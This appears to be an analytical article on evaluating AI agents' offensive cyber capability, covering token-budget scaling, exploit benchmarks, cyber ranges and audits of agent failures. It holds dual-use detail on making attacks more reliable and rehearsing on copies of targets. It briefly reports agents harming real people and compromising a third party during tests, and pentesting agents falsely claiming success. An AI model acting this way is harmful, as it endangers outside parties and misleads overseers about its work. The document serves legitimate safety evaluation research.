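An evaluator doesn't need a separate experiment for every budget. It is enough to run each task with a very high cap and record how many tokens the agent had used when it first succeeded. A run that succeeds after 3 million tokens counts as a failure at a budget of 2 million and as a success at 5 million. If run i first succeeds after κᵢ tokens, then

score at budget t = share of runs with κᵢ ≤ t

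McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) draw their curves this way in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models.

Such a curve can't fall as the budget grows, so the score at one budget is a lower bound on the score at any larger one. McFadyen and colleagues use the last doubling of the budget to judge whether a curve is still rising. If a model scores 60% at 5 million tokens and 62% at 10 million, it is gaining 2/log₁₀(2), or about 6.6, percentage points per tenfold increase in budget. They treat a rate below 1 point as flat.

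A flat curve may only mean that the agent stopped early. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), two agents finished their projects after using less than half of their budget for model calls. One declared its work complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the paper. *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026) describes a model that passed only 1 of 48 runs because it used up its token budget before writing anything. Either the budget or the way the model worked could be at fault.

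Token totals are large because the model rereads the record of its work on every turn. If each turn adds 3,000 tokens, the record is 150,000 tokens long after 50 turns, but the model has read 3.8 million tokens in total. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) reports that this input, rather than the text the agent writes, makes up most of the cost of coding tasks. For very long runs, evaluators use compaction, in which the model replaces the older part of the record with a summary so that the record still fits in its context window.

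### Hacking tasks at 50 million tokens

AISI and Irregular, a company that tests the security risks of AI models, together tested models on hacking tasks across a range of budgets. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026) reports the results. Each organization used some of its own private tasks and compared models released in November 2025 with earlier ones. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per run, and Irregular allowed up to 1,000 turns. They estimate that recent models can make good use of 10 to 50 times the usual budget.

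The older models gained a little from the larger budgets, while the newer ones kept improving as the budget grew. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, so stopping the test at 10 million would have made those tasks seem beyond the models' ability.

Each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points. AISI gives the example of a model that might score 5% at 2 million tokens and 30% at 50 million, which is about 5.4 points per doubling. At that rate, the next 5.4 points would take another 50 million tokens, and the 5.4 after that another 100 million.

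These runs were cheap. At the 50-million-token limit, the average run cost AISI about $10 and the most expensive cost less than $60. Irregular paid under $1 per run on easier tasks, up to $20 on most hard ones and close to $100 on a few. Evaluators face large bills because they run many tasks many times, but an attacker with one target pays only for the runs against it.

AISI and Irregular had too few runs to determine exact success rates, and they could not fully separate the model's effect from the scaffold's. Token budgets have grown since then, and some frontier evaluations now need hundreds of millions of tokens, according to AISI's *Optimal stopping* (2026).

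### One long attempt or ten short ones

In July 2026, AISI published a wider study, *More compute, more capability*, covering software, mathematics, academic questions and medicine as well as hacking. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25% on two software benchmarks, Terminal-Bench 2.0 and SWE-bench Pro. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions, performance had improved by about 22% when the budget reached 5 million tokens.

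McFadyen and colleagues give details for six models, from Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. They also tested whether a token budget is more likely to produce a success in one long run or split equally among ten independent runs. The ten runs count as a success if any one succeeds.

| Benchmark | Top of usual budget → tested budget (tokens) | Gain, in points | One long run | Ten short runs |
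|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 7.3 million → 10 million | 1.3 | 65.7% | 72.0% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 16 million → 30 million | 0.3 | 67.3% | 70.1% |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million → 10 million | 11.7 | 62.5% | 65.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 → 5 million | 11.9 | 41.7% | 60.6% |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 → 10 million | 0.3 | 50.1% | 78.4% |

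The 25% gain on software therefore comes almost entirely from budgets that some evaluators already use. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because it is based on 12 problems and varied widely between models.

Splitting a token budget across several short runs only helps once each run is long enough to finish the task. On HealthBench, ten runs beat one once the total budget reached about 23,000 tokens, but on SWE-bench Pro the total had to reach somewhere between 23 million and 30 million. The benefit of splitting was also smaller for newer models. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did better with one long run.

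Ten short runs need a target that can be reset between runs and a verifier that can reliably pick out a good result. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) found that, on general agent tasks, ten leading models often failed to pick out a good answer they had already produced. In the same tests, performance levelled off as long runs continued.

When attempts are scored externally, choosing the best one is no longer a problem. METR's RE-Bench sets machine learning tasks on which the agent can usually see its score as it works. joelbkr notes in *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher* that the score from a single long attempt on RE-Bench typically levels off, while the best score from a growing number of short attempts keeps improving.

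Against a live system that can't be reset, an attacker has only the long run, and newer models get more out of one.

### Human time and tokens

The longer a task takes a person, the more tokens an agent tends to need. AISI took the cheapest successful run on each of 211 software tasks from METR and 78 of its own hacking tasks, and compared its token use with the time a skilled person would need. The relationship followed a power law:

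tokens needed ∝ (human time)^b, with b between about 0.7 and 1.0

A task that takes a person ten times as long needs about five to ten times as many tokens. A fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first, even if the agent has the skill to do them. One of AISI's simulated network attacks would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

AISI also gives round figures of thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour and billions for a week. These figures grow much faster with task length than the fitted law implies. Even with b = 1, a 40-hour week of work should need only 2,400 times as many tokens as a one-minute task, or millions to tens of millions. The round figures may describe typical runs, while the law may describe those that use the fewest tokens, but AISI does not explain the difference.

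Other evidence suggests that human judgement is a poor guide to how many tokens a particular task will use. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* found that people's difficulty ratings only weakly matched the number of tokens coding agents used. The two results are compatible if human time predicts tokens well across a range from minutes to days but poorly among tasks of similar length. Difficulty ratings and working time are also different measures.

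The link with human time affects estimates of a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes with a given probability. At the frontier, the 80% horizon on AISI's hacking tasks rose from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million. The horizon of one somewhat weaker model rose from 40 minutes to 4 hours.

The budget grew twentyfold and the frontier horizon about sevenfold. The power law implies that the horizon would have grown at least twentyfold if tokens had been the only obstacle. Other obstacles, such as mistakes the models could not recover from or steps they could not do, must therefore have caused much of the failure on longer tasks.

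Estimates of progress also depend on the token budget. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives a February 2026 estimate that horizons had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, a pace that later models exceeded. For models from the year before the July study, the trend is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. The technology news site The Decoder, in *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*, puts the doubling time at 40 to 50 days with the larger budget and 67 to 91 days with the smaller one.

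A separate study of hacking tasks by Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, found a similar result. According to a summary, *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, GPT-5.3 Codex's 50% horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when the researchers reran its failures with 10 million tokens. The reruns gave each failed task a second try as well as a larger budget, so the retry may explain some of the rise.

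### Cost per success

A larger budget also makes failed runs more expensive. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* proposes a measure that counts both effects:

cost per success = total cost of all runs / number of successful runs

If runs cost $1 each and 1% of them succeed, a success costs $100 on average. An attacker who dismisses a 1% success rate as negligible may well still be able to afford $100. However, the chance of at least one success in 100 independent runs is 63%, and reaching 95% takes 299 runs.

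Suppose an evaluator runs a hard task 100 times and calculates the results at spending caps of $1, $5, and $20. One run succeeds just before reaching $1. By $5, ten runs in total have succeeded, at an average cost of $3. By $20, six more have succeeded, with those six averaging $10. Every failed run costs the full cap.

| Cap per run | Successes | Total cost | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
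| $1 | 1 | $100 | $100 |
| $5 | 10 | $480 | $48 |
| $20 | 16 | $1,770 | $111 |

The $1 cap stops runs that were about to succeed, while the $20 cap lets many runs that will never succeed keep spending. An attacker who can retry freely does best with $5 runs. An attacker with only one attempt does better with the $20 cap, which raises the chance of success from 10% to 16%. AISI and Irregular also found that cost per success fell and then rose as budgets grew on their difficult tasks.

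Irregular reports that a leading model solved a cryptography challenge in 1.7% of runs at an average of $3.81 per run, or $224 per success. The model solved a network attack challenge in 4.16% of runs at $40.18 per run, or $965 per success. Successful runs of the second challenge cost only $7.15 on average, so nearly all the money was spent on failed runs that continued to the 1,000-step limit. If every successful run had cost about that much, an $8 cap per run would have brought the cost per success below $200.

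The dollar figures are less precise than they look. One success in 24 runs would give a rate of 4.16%. If the rate came from a sample that small, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1% to 21%, and the cost per success from about $190 to $38,000.

Irregular intends the measure for attackers who can try many targets and lose little when they fail. It works badly for an attack on one well-defended system, where a failure may rule out another try. Prices also change, so a task too expensive for an attacker today may be affordable in a year.

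### Where larger budgets bought little

METR (2026) tested whether its usual token budget limited Claude Opus 4.5's performance on software tasks. The model first had 8 million tokens per task in Claude Code, and its score had not clearly levelled off by the cap. When METR raised the cap to 32 million tokens, the model's time horizon barely changed.

A curve that is still rising at the token cap does not guarantee further gains at larger budgets. METR's agents could see how many tokens they had left, and METR notes that an agent short of tokens might "panic" and submit its work just before the end. That would make the curve rise near any cap. Seeing the remaining budget also complicates sweeps that calculate scores at small budgets from long runs, because an agent that knew it had fewer tokens might have worked faster. The effect may be small. In *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation*,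 showing agents their remaining tokens made no significant difference to how often they succeeded.

joelbkr writes that the limits of token scaling remain "currently unclear" to METR. Large software projects that divide into parts seem to suit it, as do machine learning experiments in which an agent can try many cheap options.

The plateau was clearest on HealthBench, where all six models levelled off within 16,000 tokens and 10 million tokens added 0.3 points. Second and third answers helped, but the models often followed a better answer with a worse one. Scoring only the first or last answer lowered results more on HealthBench than on any other benchmark.

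In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) compared attack with defence. They tested attack on 39 Cybench puzzles, with three runs each, and defence on Boss of the SOC, in which the agent searches a company's security logs to answer 31 questions about two incidents. They capped spending at $2.10 per run, then recalculated the scores as if each run had stopped at $0.80. The table leaves out models whose safeguards blocked most of the puzzles.

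| Model | Attack puzzles, $0.80 → $2.10 | Defensive questions, $0.80 → $2.10 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 76.1% → 86.4% | 73.0% → 73.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55.6% → 74.4% | 91.3% → 93.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% → 94.0% | 74.1% → 81.0% |

When the researchers reran DeepSeek on the defensive questions with a $4.20 cap, it made more searches but scored only 73.9%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

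DeepSeek's first 89 successful attacks cost about $0.34 each, including the cost of failures. Letting it run past $0.80 added 12 more at about $1.54 each. Kassianik and colleagues list higher averages, of $1.03 and $1.45 per solved puzzle, because they divide the cost of all three runs by the number of puzzles solved in an average run.

GPT-5.5, by contrast, gained more in defence than in attack. It solved most of the puzzles for less than $0.80, so it had little left to gain. Opus 4.8 had little room to improve in defence. The evidence for the claim that a larger budget helps attack more than defence therefore comes mainly from DeepSeek.

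### Whether checkable results explain the difference

AISI suggests that extra compute helps most when agents can check their own work, for example by running code or testing an attack. If so, telling a model whether its answer is right should make further attempts more useful. McFadyen and colleagues tested this by letting models submit answers repeatedly, with and without this feedback.

On Humanity's Last Exam, where the models had no tools, repeated tries added 25.2 points with verdicts and 9.3 without. On SWE-bench Pro, they added 16.0 and 12.7. The differences on the other three benchmarks were not statistically significant. For Terminal-Bench and FrontierMath, this fits AISI's explanation, because the agents could already run code and had less need of an outside verdict. The scoring without verdicts was also lenient, since it counted a correct answer even if the model later replaced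 it.

The software results show that a reliable check isn't enough if the model has nothing new to try. On SWE-bench Pro, models that received verdicts ran out of tokens in only 0.3% of runs. In 31% of runs, they kept submitting essentially the same wrong answer until the software stopped them, even though they had tokens left. In the code-repair experiments, small models also repeated their failed programs.

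The defensive agents did get feedback after each wrong answer. They learned that it was wrong and received a hint, but lost some points. Other features of the test may have hidden a benefit from larger budgets. A limit on messages cut short 14 of DeepSeek's 93 runs at the $4.20 cap, compared with 8 at $2.10. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 could also earn at least half of the points from the questions alone, without looking at the logs, which suggests they remembered some of the answers.

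The more important difference between attack and defense may be the feedback an agent gets before its final answer. An agent can usually see when a step in an attack has worked, and can spend more of its budget building on it. A search of security logs returns records whether or not they matter to the case. Kassianik and colleagues found that extra money in the defensive test often paid for more searches after the agent had missed the important clue.

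## Tests against emulated targets

Evaluators test agents on emulated targets to get closer to the conditions of a real intrusion than hacking puzzles do. A puzzle usually tests one skill, and its designer has made sure that a solution exists, whereas a real intrusion can take dozens of steps across many computers and may be impossible. Some emulated targets are copies of real software with known flaws, and others are cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for practising attacks.

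Longer attacks expose failures that puzzles miss. According to Irregular's *CyScenarioBench*, models often do well on separate tasks but fail when they have to put them in order or fix errors they caused. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, writes that AISI moved from public puzzles to its own ranges because the puzzles were too simple and unrealistic and poorly represented defenders' monitoring.

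The feedback can also be misleading. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller et al., 2026) describes a run in which GPT-5.4 received an input meant to trigger a flaw in browser software. The input crashed a debugging version but produced only a harmless error on the release version. GPT-5.4 kept investigating and eventually turned the flaw into a working attack. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often stopped early on such tasks because they decided the flaw was not exploitable. When a tool fails, the agent also has to work out whether the tool is broken, doesn't suit this version of the target, or is carrying out an attack that could never work.

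### From a known flaw to a working attack

ExploitGym tests whether agents can go from crashing a program to taking control of it, which is much harder. Its 898 tasks come from real flaws: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 (the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript) and 193 in the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system. The agent receives the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. It must then write an exploit that runs code with unauthorized privileges. It can try the exploit on a remote target as often as it likes and ask for a reset after a failure.

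Each target holds a freshly generated secret that the agent can reach only by running unauthorised code. A run counts as a success only if the agent submits the secret and a separate judging agent, after reading the record of the run, confirms that the exploit used the assigned flaw. On 58 runs labelled by human experts, one of the two judges agreed with the experts every time and the other agreed on 56.

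Wang and colleagues ran the main test in May 2026, giving each agent one attempt of up to two hours per task, with standard protections switched off. They then reran the successful tasks with the protections on.

| Model | Secret obtained | Assigned flaw used | Also solved with protections on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 3 |
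| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 | 0 |

The official score is the number of tasks in which the agent used the assigned flaw. That is the right count for judging how serious a particular flaw is, but an attacker can use any flaw that works, so the first column is the better guide to misuse. GPT-5.5 obtained 90 of its 210 secrets without using the assigned flaw, often through a more useful one it found nearby.

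These agents relied heavily on repeated interaction. GPT-5.5's successful runs averaged 257 calls to the model and cost about $23 each, or about $260 per success when failed runs are included. Wang and colleagues tested two models with a six-hour limit. Claude Opus 4.6 stopped improving within half an hour, at about 15 successes, while Mythos Preview, the stronger model, was still solving new tasks well past two hours.

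Kernel flaws were the hardest, partly because the feedback is poor. A crash leaves little information, and many of the flaws depend on timing that the attacker can't fully control. Mythos Preview solved 12 kernel tasks, GPT-5.5 solved 22, and no other model solved more than one.

### Sixteen steps towards control

A pass-or-fail score doesn't show how far a failed attempt got. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) therefore divides exploitation into 16 capabilities, from reaching the faulty code to running any code the attacker chooses. It covers 41 known flaws in V8, with V8's normal protections on. For each flaw, the agent receives the patch that fixed it, which shows where the flaw was.

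The agent can rebuild and modify its own copy of V8, but the grading software runs each submission on unmodified versions. To check whether an exploit can read protected memory, for example, the software places a random number there and requires the exploit to return it. It repeats such checks with different memory layouts, so an exploit that relies on a fixed location fails. The agent can submit any number of times, but it learns only which capabilities it has demonstrated. This is close to an ideal verifier for a retry loop because a wrong attempt has almost no chance of passing.

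In May, with a limit of 300 turns, Mythos Preview achieved full code execution on 18 of the 41 flaws. Of eight publicly available models, only GPT-5.5 did so, on one flaw and only in OpenAI's own coding tool. Coaching during the run helped some models and hurt others, but did not get any public model to full code execution.

By September, GPT-6 Astra had reached 100%. The table gives scores from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of the model.

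| Benchmark | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitGym | 22.0% | 30.4% | 30.3% | 42.4% |
| ExploitBench | 70% | – | 78.5% | 100% |
| ExploitBench, newer flaws | – | – | 5.5% | 39.0% |

The ExploitGym scores are not directly comparable with the May results, because OpenAI limited tokens instead of time and used a newer version with 869 tasks that keeps agents offline (OpenAI, *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, 2026). Agents running ExploitGym had earlier compromised a third party's systems in what OpenAI calls the Hugging Face incident. Despite the differences between the tests, the rise from 17% for the best model in May to 42% is large. The highest possible score is unknown, because Wang and colleagues did not have a working exploit for every flaw and some may be impossible to exploit.

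The 100% on ExploitBench is a best-of-five score. OpenAI gave Astra five attempts at each flaw and full credit if any of them achieved code execution. An agent that succeeded on 60% of its attempts at every flaw would also have about a two-in-three chance of scoring 100%. The best-of-five score is the relevant measure for an attacker who can retry, but it is weak evidence of how often a single attempt succeeds.

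OpenAI believes that Astra's previous exposure to old flaws may also have inflated its score. In OpenAI's example, Astra failed to exploit a flaw from 2023, then recalled a different one from 2024 and used that instead. ExploitGym's judge would have rejected that solution.

To limit this problem, OpenAI built a new test set from 20 high-severity V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ends (*Path to Astra*, 2026). Astra scored 39.0% on it, compared with 5.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also found and exploited two previously unreported flaws, which it can't have remembered.

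The drop from 100% to 39% is only a rough measure of contamination. The newer flaws may be harder, and OpenAI describes the newer result as a rate of code execution, which may be an average over attempts instead of a best-of-five score. But Sol's score fell by a much larger proportion than the other model's, so testing on old flaws seems to have made the gap between the two models look smaller than it is.

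Irregular, an outside tester, gave Astra 226 challenges based on real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for Sol. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that these successes did not extend to fully hardened targets. However, OpenAI's own experts saw Astra break into a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. The two companies may define "hardened" differently, and OpenAI's runs were unusually well resourced, with up to 64 subagents (copies of the model that work on parts of the job).

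### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

Breaking into one program is often only the start of an attack. AISI built The Last Ones, a simulated company network, to test what follows. The agent has to complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the test, doing so in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Each run had a budget of 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached that limit.

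The same model failed on AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on an industrial control system. It got stuck in the office part of the network, so the failure is weak evidence about its skill with industrial equipment. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* gives Cooling Tower's length as seven steps, so a short attack can evidently be harder than a longer one.

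In May, AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview. It finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10.

On a chain this long, an agent that recovers from slightly more of its errors could double its completion rate. If all 32 steps were equally hard and any failure ended the run, an agent would need a 96.3% success rate per step to finish three runs in ten, and 98.4% to finish six in ten. With only ten runs per version, though, the difference on The Last Ones could also be due to chance.

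Both ranges were easy targets in some ways. The networks were small and weakly defended, and the agent started with access that a real attacker would first have to gain. Nobody was watching for intruders, and the agent faced no penalty for setting off alerts.

### Zero Energy

AISI's next ranges had stronger defences. Its work was interrupted in August, when agents in one of its tests acted against real people. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests and resumed most of its testing around the start of October.

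AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months on it, with help from the security firm SpecterOps and a design review by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The network has separate corporate, management and research sections, encrypted or signed internal traffic, and software that automatically looks for attacks on each computer. AISI did not plant a weak path for the agent to find, as it had in earlier ranges.

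The agent began with a connection to the network but no account. It had to gain administrative control of the Windows computers in the research section, and AISI gave it no guidance beyond that goal. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) and Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) report the results.

| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
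|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

Twelve successes in twelve runs are strong evidence of a high success rate, but the true rate could plausibly be as low as about 74%. GPT-6 Astra's 11 out of 11 is a little weaker as evidence because it leaves out runs that did not finish. If the model was having the most trouble in those runs, the result overstates its success rate.

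Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, quotes AISI's technical report, which describes how the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and "built or repaired their own tools". AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges. If standard software fails against a particular system, an agent that can repair tools doesn't have to abandon the attack. It can treat the failure as a bug to fix, much as a coding agent treats a failed test.

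AISI did not test the models without the ability to run things and try again, so the results don't show how many runs depended on it. GPT-5.6 Sol also failed every time on the same range, so this ability was not enough without a model that could work out what to change.

### Differences from a live attack

AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the test, as evaluators usually do when measuring capability, so the results don't show what an ordinary customer could do. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, switching OpenAI's default safety filters back on stopped GPT-5.5 from making any progress towards an exploit.

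A setup error in the range's router let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones, so the runs don't show whether the models could have completed that first stage. A Windows protection was off because it didn't work well inside the simulation, and the computers lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.

The most important thing Zero Energy lacks is a response from defenders. Its protective software ran automatically, but no person or AI system investigated alerts, shut down accounts or disconnected computers. The median run lasted 15.4 hours, which would give a staffed security team time to notice an attack and act. Irregular's tests suggest that such a response could matter a good deal. Astra succeeded in all its simulated network attacks but averaged 52% on tasks that required avoiding detection, almost the same as Sol's 51%.

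*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) has one AI agent defend a network while another attacks it. In at least one setup, the defender kept the attacker from capturing any flags. RAND recommends testing agents against active defenders, because puzzles and passive targets leave out the active defense found in a real attack.

Other differences could make real networks easier to attack. Zero Energy was small and had neither the forgotten old systems that accumulate in large organisations nor employees who might make mistakes. It also had no cloud services, which most organisations now depend on and which add both protections and ways in. AISI notes that a better scaffold, a larger budget or a person guiding the agent could improve the results. It did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

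### Rehearsing on a copy

Emulated targets are useful to attackers as well as evaluators. An attacker with only one chance at a live network can practise on a copy first and do most of the debugging where mistakes have no consequences.

The agent in the earlier ten-step example had a 2.8% chance of getting every step right in one pass. If it first practises on a copy of the target until all ten steps work, its chance of success on the live target depends on how often a step that worked on the copy also works there.

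| Chance that a rehearsed step works on the real target | Chance that all ten work |
|---|---|
| 99% | 90% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 80% | 11% |

Rehearsing on even a mediocre copy is better than not rehearsing, but the benefit falls quickly as the copy gets worse. The calculation assumes that any mismatch ends the attack, so an agent that can adjust during the live attempt would do better.

For widely used software, an attacker can often make a very good copy of the target by installing the same version, but small differences can still matter. In OpenAI's browser test, Astra produced a working attack after 29 hours, but the experts then found that the browser it had attacked lacked some of the protections in the public release. Adapting the attack to the official version took another 12 hours. The first stage had accidentally served as a rehearsal, and it probably saved a lot of work, since the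 second stage was so much shorter. But Astra adapted the attack in a laboratory, where it could keep trying. If it had first encountered the missing protections on a target that allowed only one attempt, the attack would probably have failed.

An exploit that works on an emulated target may fail on the real one if the emulation leaves out the real target's protections. When Wang and colleagues restored the standard protections, Mythos Preview solved only 45 of the 157 tasks it had solved without them. Finished exploits would probably transfer less often than that, because the model had a chance to write new ones for the protected versions.

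A copy of a target can also have the wrong version or settings. Wang and colleagues note that a change in either can alter a kernel's behaviour so much that an attack has to be redesigned. Copies go out of date too. Lee and Brumley fixed the version of every piece of software in their benchmark because an exploit that works today may fail after an update.

An outsider may know which products a company uses on its private network but not how they connect, which accounts can access what, or which actions trigger an alert. The attacker can learn some of this by probing the real network, but each probe risks detection. Rehearsal therefore helps most with the parts of an attack that depend on standard software, and least with avoiding detection.

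## Audits of how repair loops fail

A benchmark score measures how often an agent fails, but not why. An agent that runs out of turns one step from the goal gets the same zero as one that attacked the wrong page from the start. Researchers tell such cases apart by reading the record of each run and noting where the loop failed. The agent may accept a wrong result (a false success), stop before the job is done, repeat an action that has already failed, or lose track of something it found earlier. Many failed runs contain more than one of these errors.

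### Claimed and confirmed break-ins

*From Assistant to Agent* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) audited 360 runs of penetration-testing systems, which attack a computer system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. The researchers set up 20 targets, mostly web applications, each with a publicly known flaw. In each run, the testing system received the flaw's identifier and a goal, such as returning the contents of a certain file. The study covered EnIGMA; PentestGPT, whose commands a person carries out; and PentestAgent, a simple agent that runs its own commands. Each system ran three times per target with GPT-4.1, then three times with GPT-5.1.

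The researchers read every record by hand. They confirmed a success only if the record showed that the system had obtained the required evidence by exploiting the assigned flaw. The systems claimed 132 successes, and the researchers confirmed 69. The other 63 claims came from the 291 failed runs, so 22% of failed runs ended in a claim of success. Some of those claims rested on guesses or on odd responses from the target. The rules also excluded answers that a system reached by another route, which would still be useful to an attacker, so the share of worthless claims may be a little lower.

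Wei and colleagues argue that an attacker can usually tell whether a break-in worked. Proof was available in all 20 of these tasks, but the agent had to fetch it and read it correctly. No contest software accepted or rejected flags, so the agent had to judge for itself whether it had succeeded, and it did so poorly.

The table shows how many of the 60 runs in each row succeeded and how many failed with each problem. A failed run can appear in several columns.

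| System and model | Confirmed success | Misjudged success | Repeated a failed action | Drifted from the attack | Built a faulty attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PentestGPT, GPT-4.1 | 4 | 18 | 29 | 28 | 35 |
| PentestGPT, GPT-5.1 | 15 | 3 | 37 | 23 | 28 |
| PentestAgent, GPT-4.1 | 6 | 26 | 41 | 18 | 48 |
| PentestAgent, GPT-5.1 | 19 | 17 | 16 | 9 | 38 |
| EnIGMA, GPT-4.1 | 13 | 38 | 40 | 43 | 43 |
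| EnIGMA, GPT-5.1 | 12 | 43 | 31 | 42 | 43 |

Misjudged success appears in 145 failed runs, more than twice the number of false claims, because it includes mistakes made partway through a run. In one case, PentestGPT got an error page from the target, treated it as proof that its command had executed, and went on to the next step.

The newer model nearly eliminated this problem in PentestGPT but not in EnIGMA, where it became slightly more common. Yu and colleagues suggest that once EnIGMA has settled on the wrong part of a target, its repair loop keeps refining the same bad idea and treats weak signals as success. This explanation fits the results, but the study didn't test it by changing EnIGMA's design.

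Two researchers labelled the failed runs independently and agreed on about 85% of the labels, so differences of a few runs mean little. Both models are also much less capable than current ones.

### Stopping at the wrong time

Erdem (2026), in *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, measured how much a model's behaviour varies between runs under identical conditions. Four models each attacked the same machine 100 times, with up to 25 turns per run. The machine ran three services, each with a simple, well-known weakness, and a run succeeded if the agent exploited all three. The models are old, and all but Claude Sonnet 4 are small.

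| Outcome of 100 runs | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen2.5-Coder 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploited all three services | 85 | 61 | 56 | 25 |
| Declared completion too soon | 0 | 0 | 21 | 52 |
| Gave up within three turns | 8 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Ran out of turns | 7 | 0 | 23 | 3 |
| Lost to provider errors | 0 | 39 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-4o-mini reached the turn limit in 72 runs. In 49 of them, it had already exploited all three services but kept going. In the other 28 runs, it declared that it had finished, and it was wrong 21 times. An evaluator who required a correct finish signal would have recorded a success rate of 7% instead of 56%.

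Qwen's main problem was stopping after partial success. In 51 of its 52 premature completions, it had exploited one or two of the services. Gemini stopped early eight times because a first scan suggested that the machine was offline and it didn't try another kind of scan.

All of Claude's failures occurred because Anthropic's servers were overloaded during part of the test and the scaffold did not retry after that kind of error. An early draft of the study counted the 91 error messages as safety refusals, so an outage would have been mistaken for evidence that safeguards work. Erdem went back to the logs and found that every one was a server error. They had arrived in about half a second, much faster than the model's normal replies.

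### Repeating what has already failed

In two-thirds of the failed runs in the penetration-testing audit, the agent repeated an action or assumption that the same run had already shown to be wrong. This happened in 75% of failed runs where the agent had drifted from the assigned attack, compared with 56% where it had not.

Some repair loops fail even when the model receives feedback. In one run that Yu and colleagues describe, EnIGMA's scaffold returned a message saying that an edit had not been applied and that the model should not try it again, but the model later did. Small models in the code-repair experiments behaved similarly when they responded to an error message with a near-copy of the failed program.

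Switching to GPT-5.1 had mixed effects here too. The number of runs with repetition fell from 41 to 16 in PentestAgent but rose from 29 to 37 in PentestGPT. PentestGPT also got further into its attacks with the newer model, which may have given it more chances to repeat itself.

Erdem's study can't show how often models get stuck without intervention. Its scaffold prompted the agent to move on if three replies in a row began with the same text, or if the agent spent three turns in the same stage of exploitation. No run was classified as stuck in a loop, but the study had no comparison group without this rule. An attacker could easily add the rule, since it takes only a few lines of code.

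Erdem also reports a "self-correction rate", which was 1.0 for Gemini. This measure is much weaker than the one used for code repair because it counts any new command after a timeout or a blocked command, whether or not the new command works.

### Losing track of earlier results

A model loses any result that drops out of its scaffold's record. Erdem's scaffold kept the full record for Qwen but only about the last five exchanges for the other three models. In 57% of runs, Qwen took a password it had found on one service and tried it on another, which Claude and Gemini never did.

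The order of attack explains why Claude and Gemini reused the password less at least as well as forgetting does. GPT-4o-mini had the same shortened record, yet it reused the password in 49% of runs. Qwen and GPT-4o-mini usually started with the service that held the password, while Claude's successful runs generally reached that service last, after the agent had already got into the service the password would have opened.

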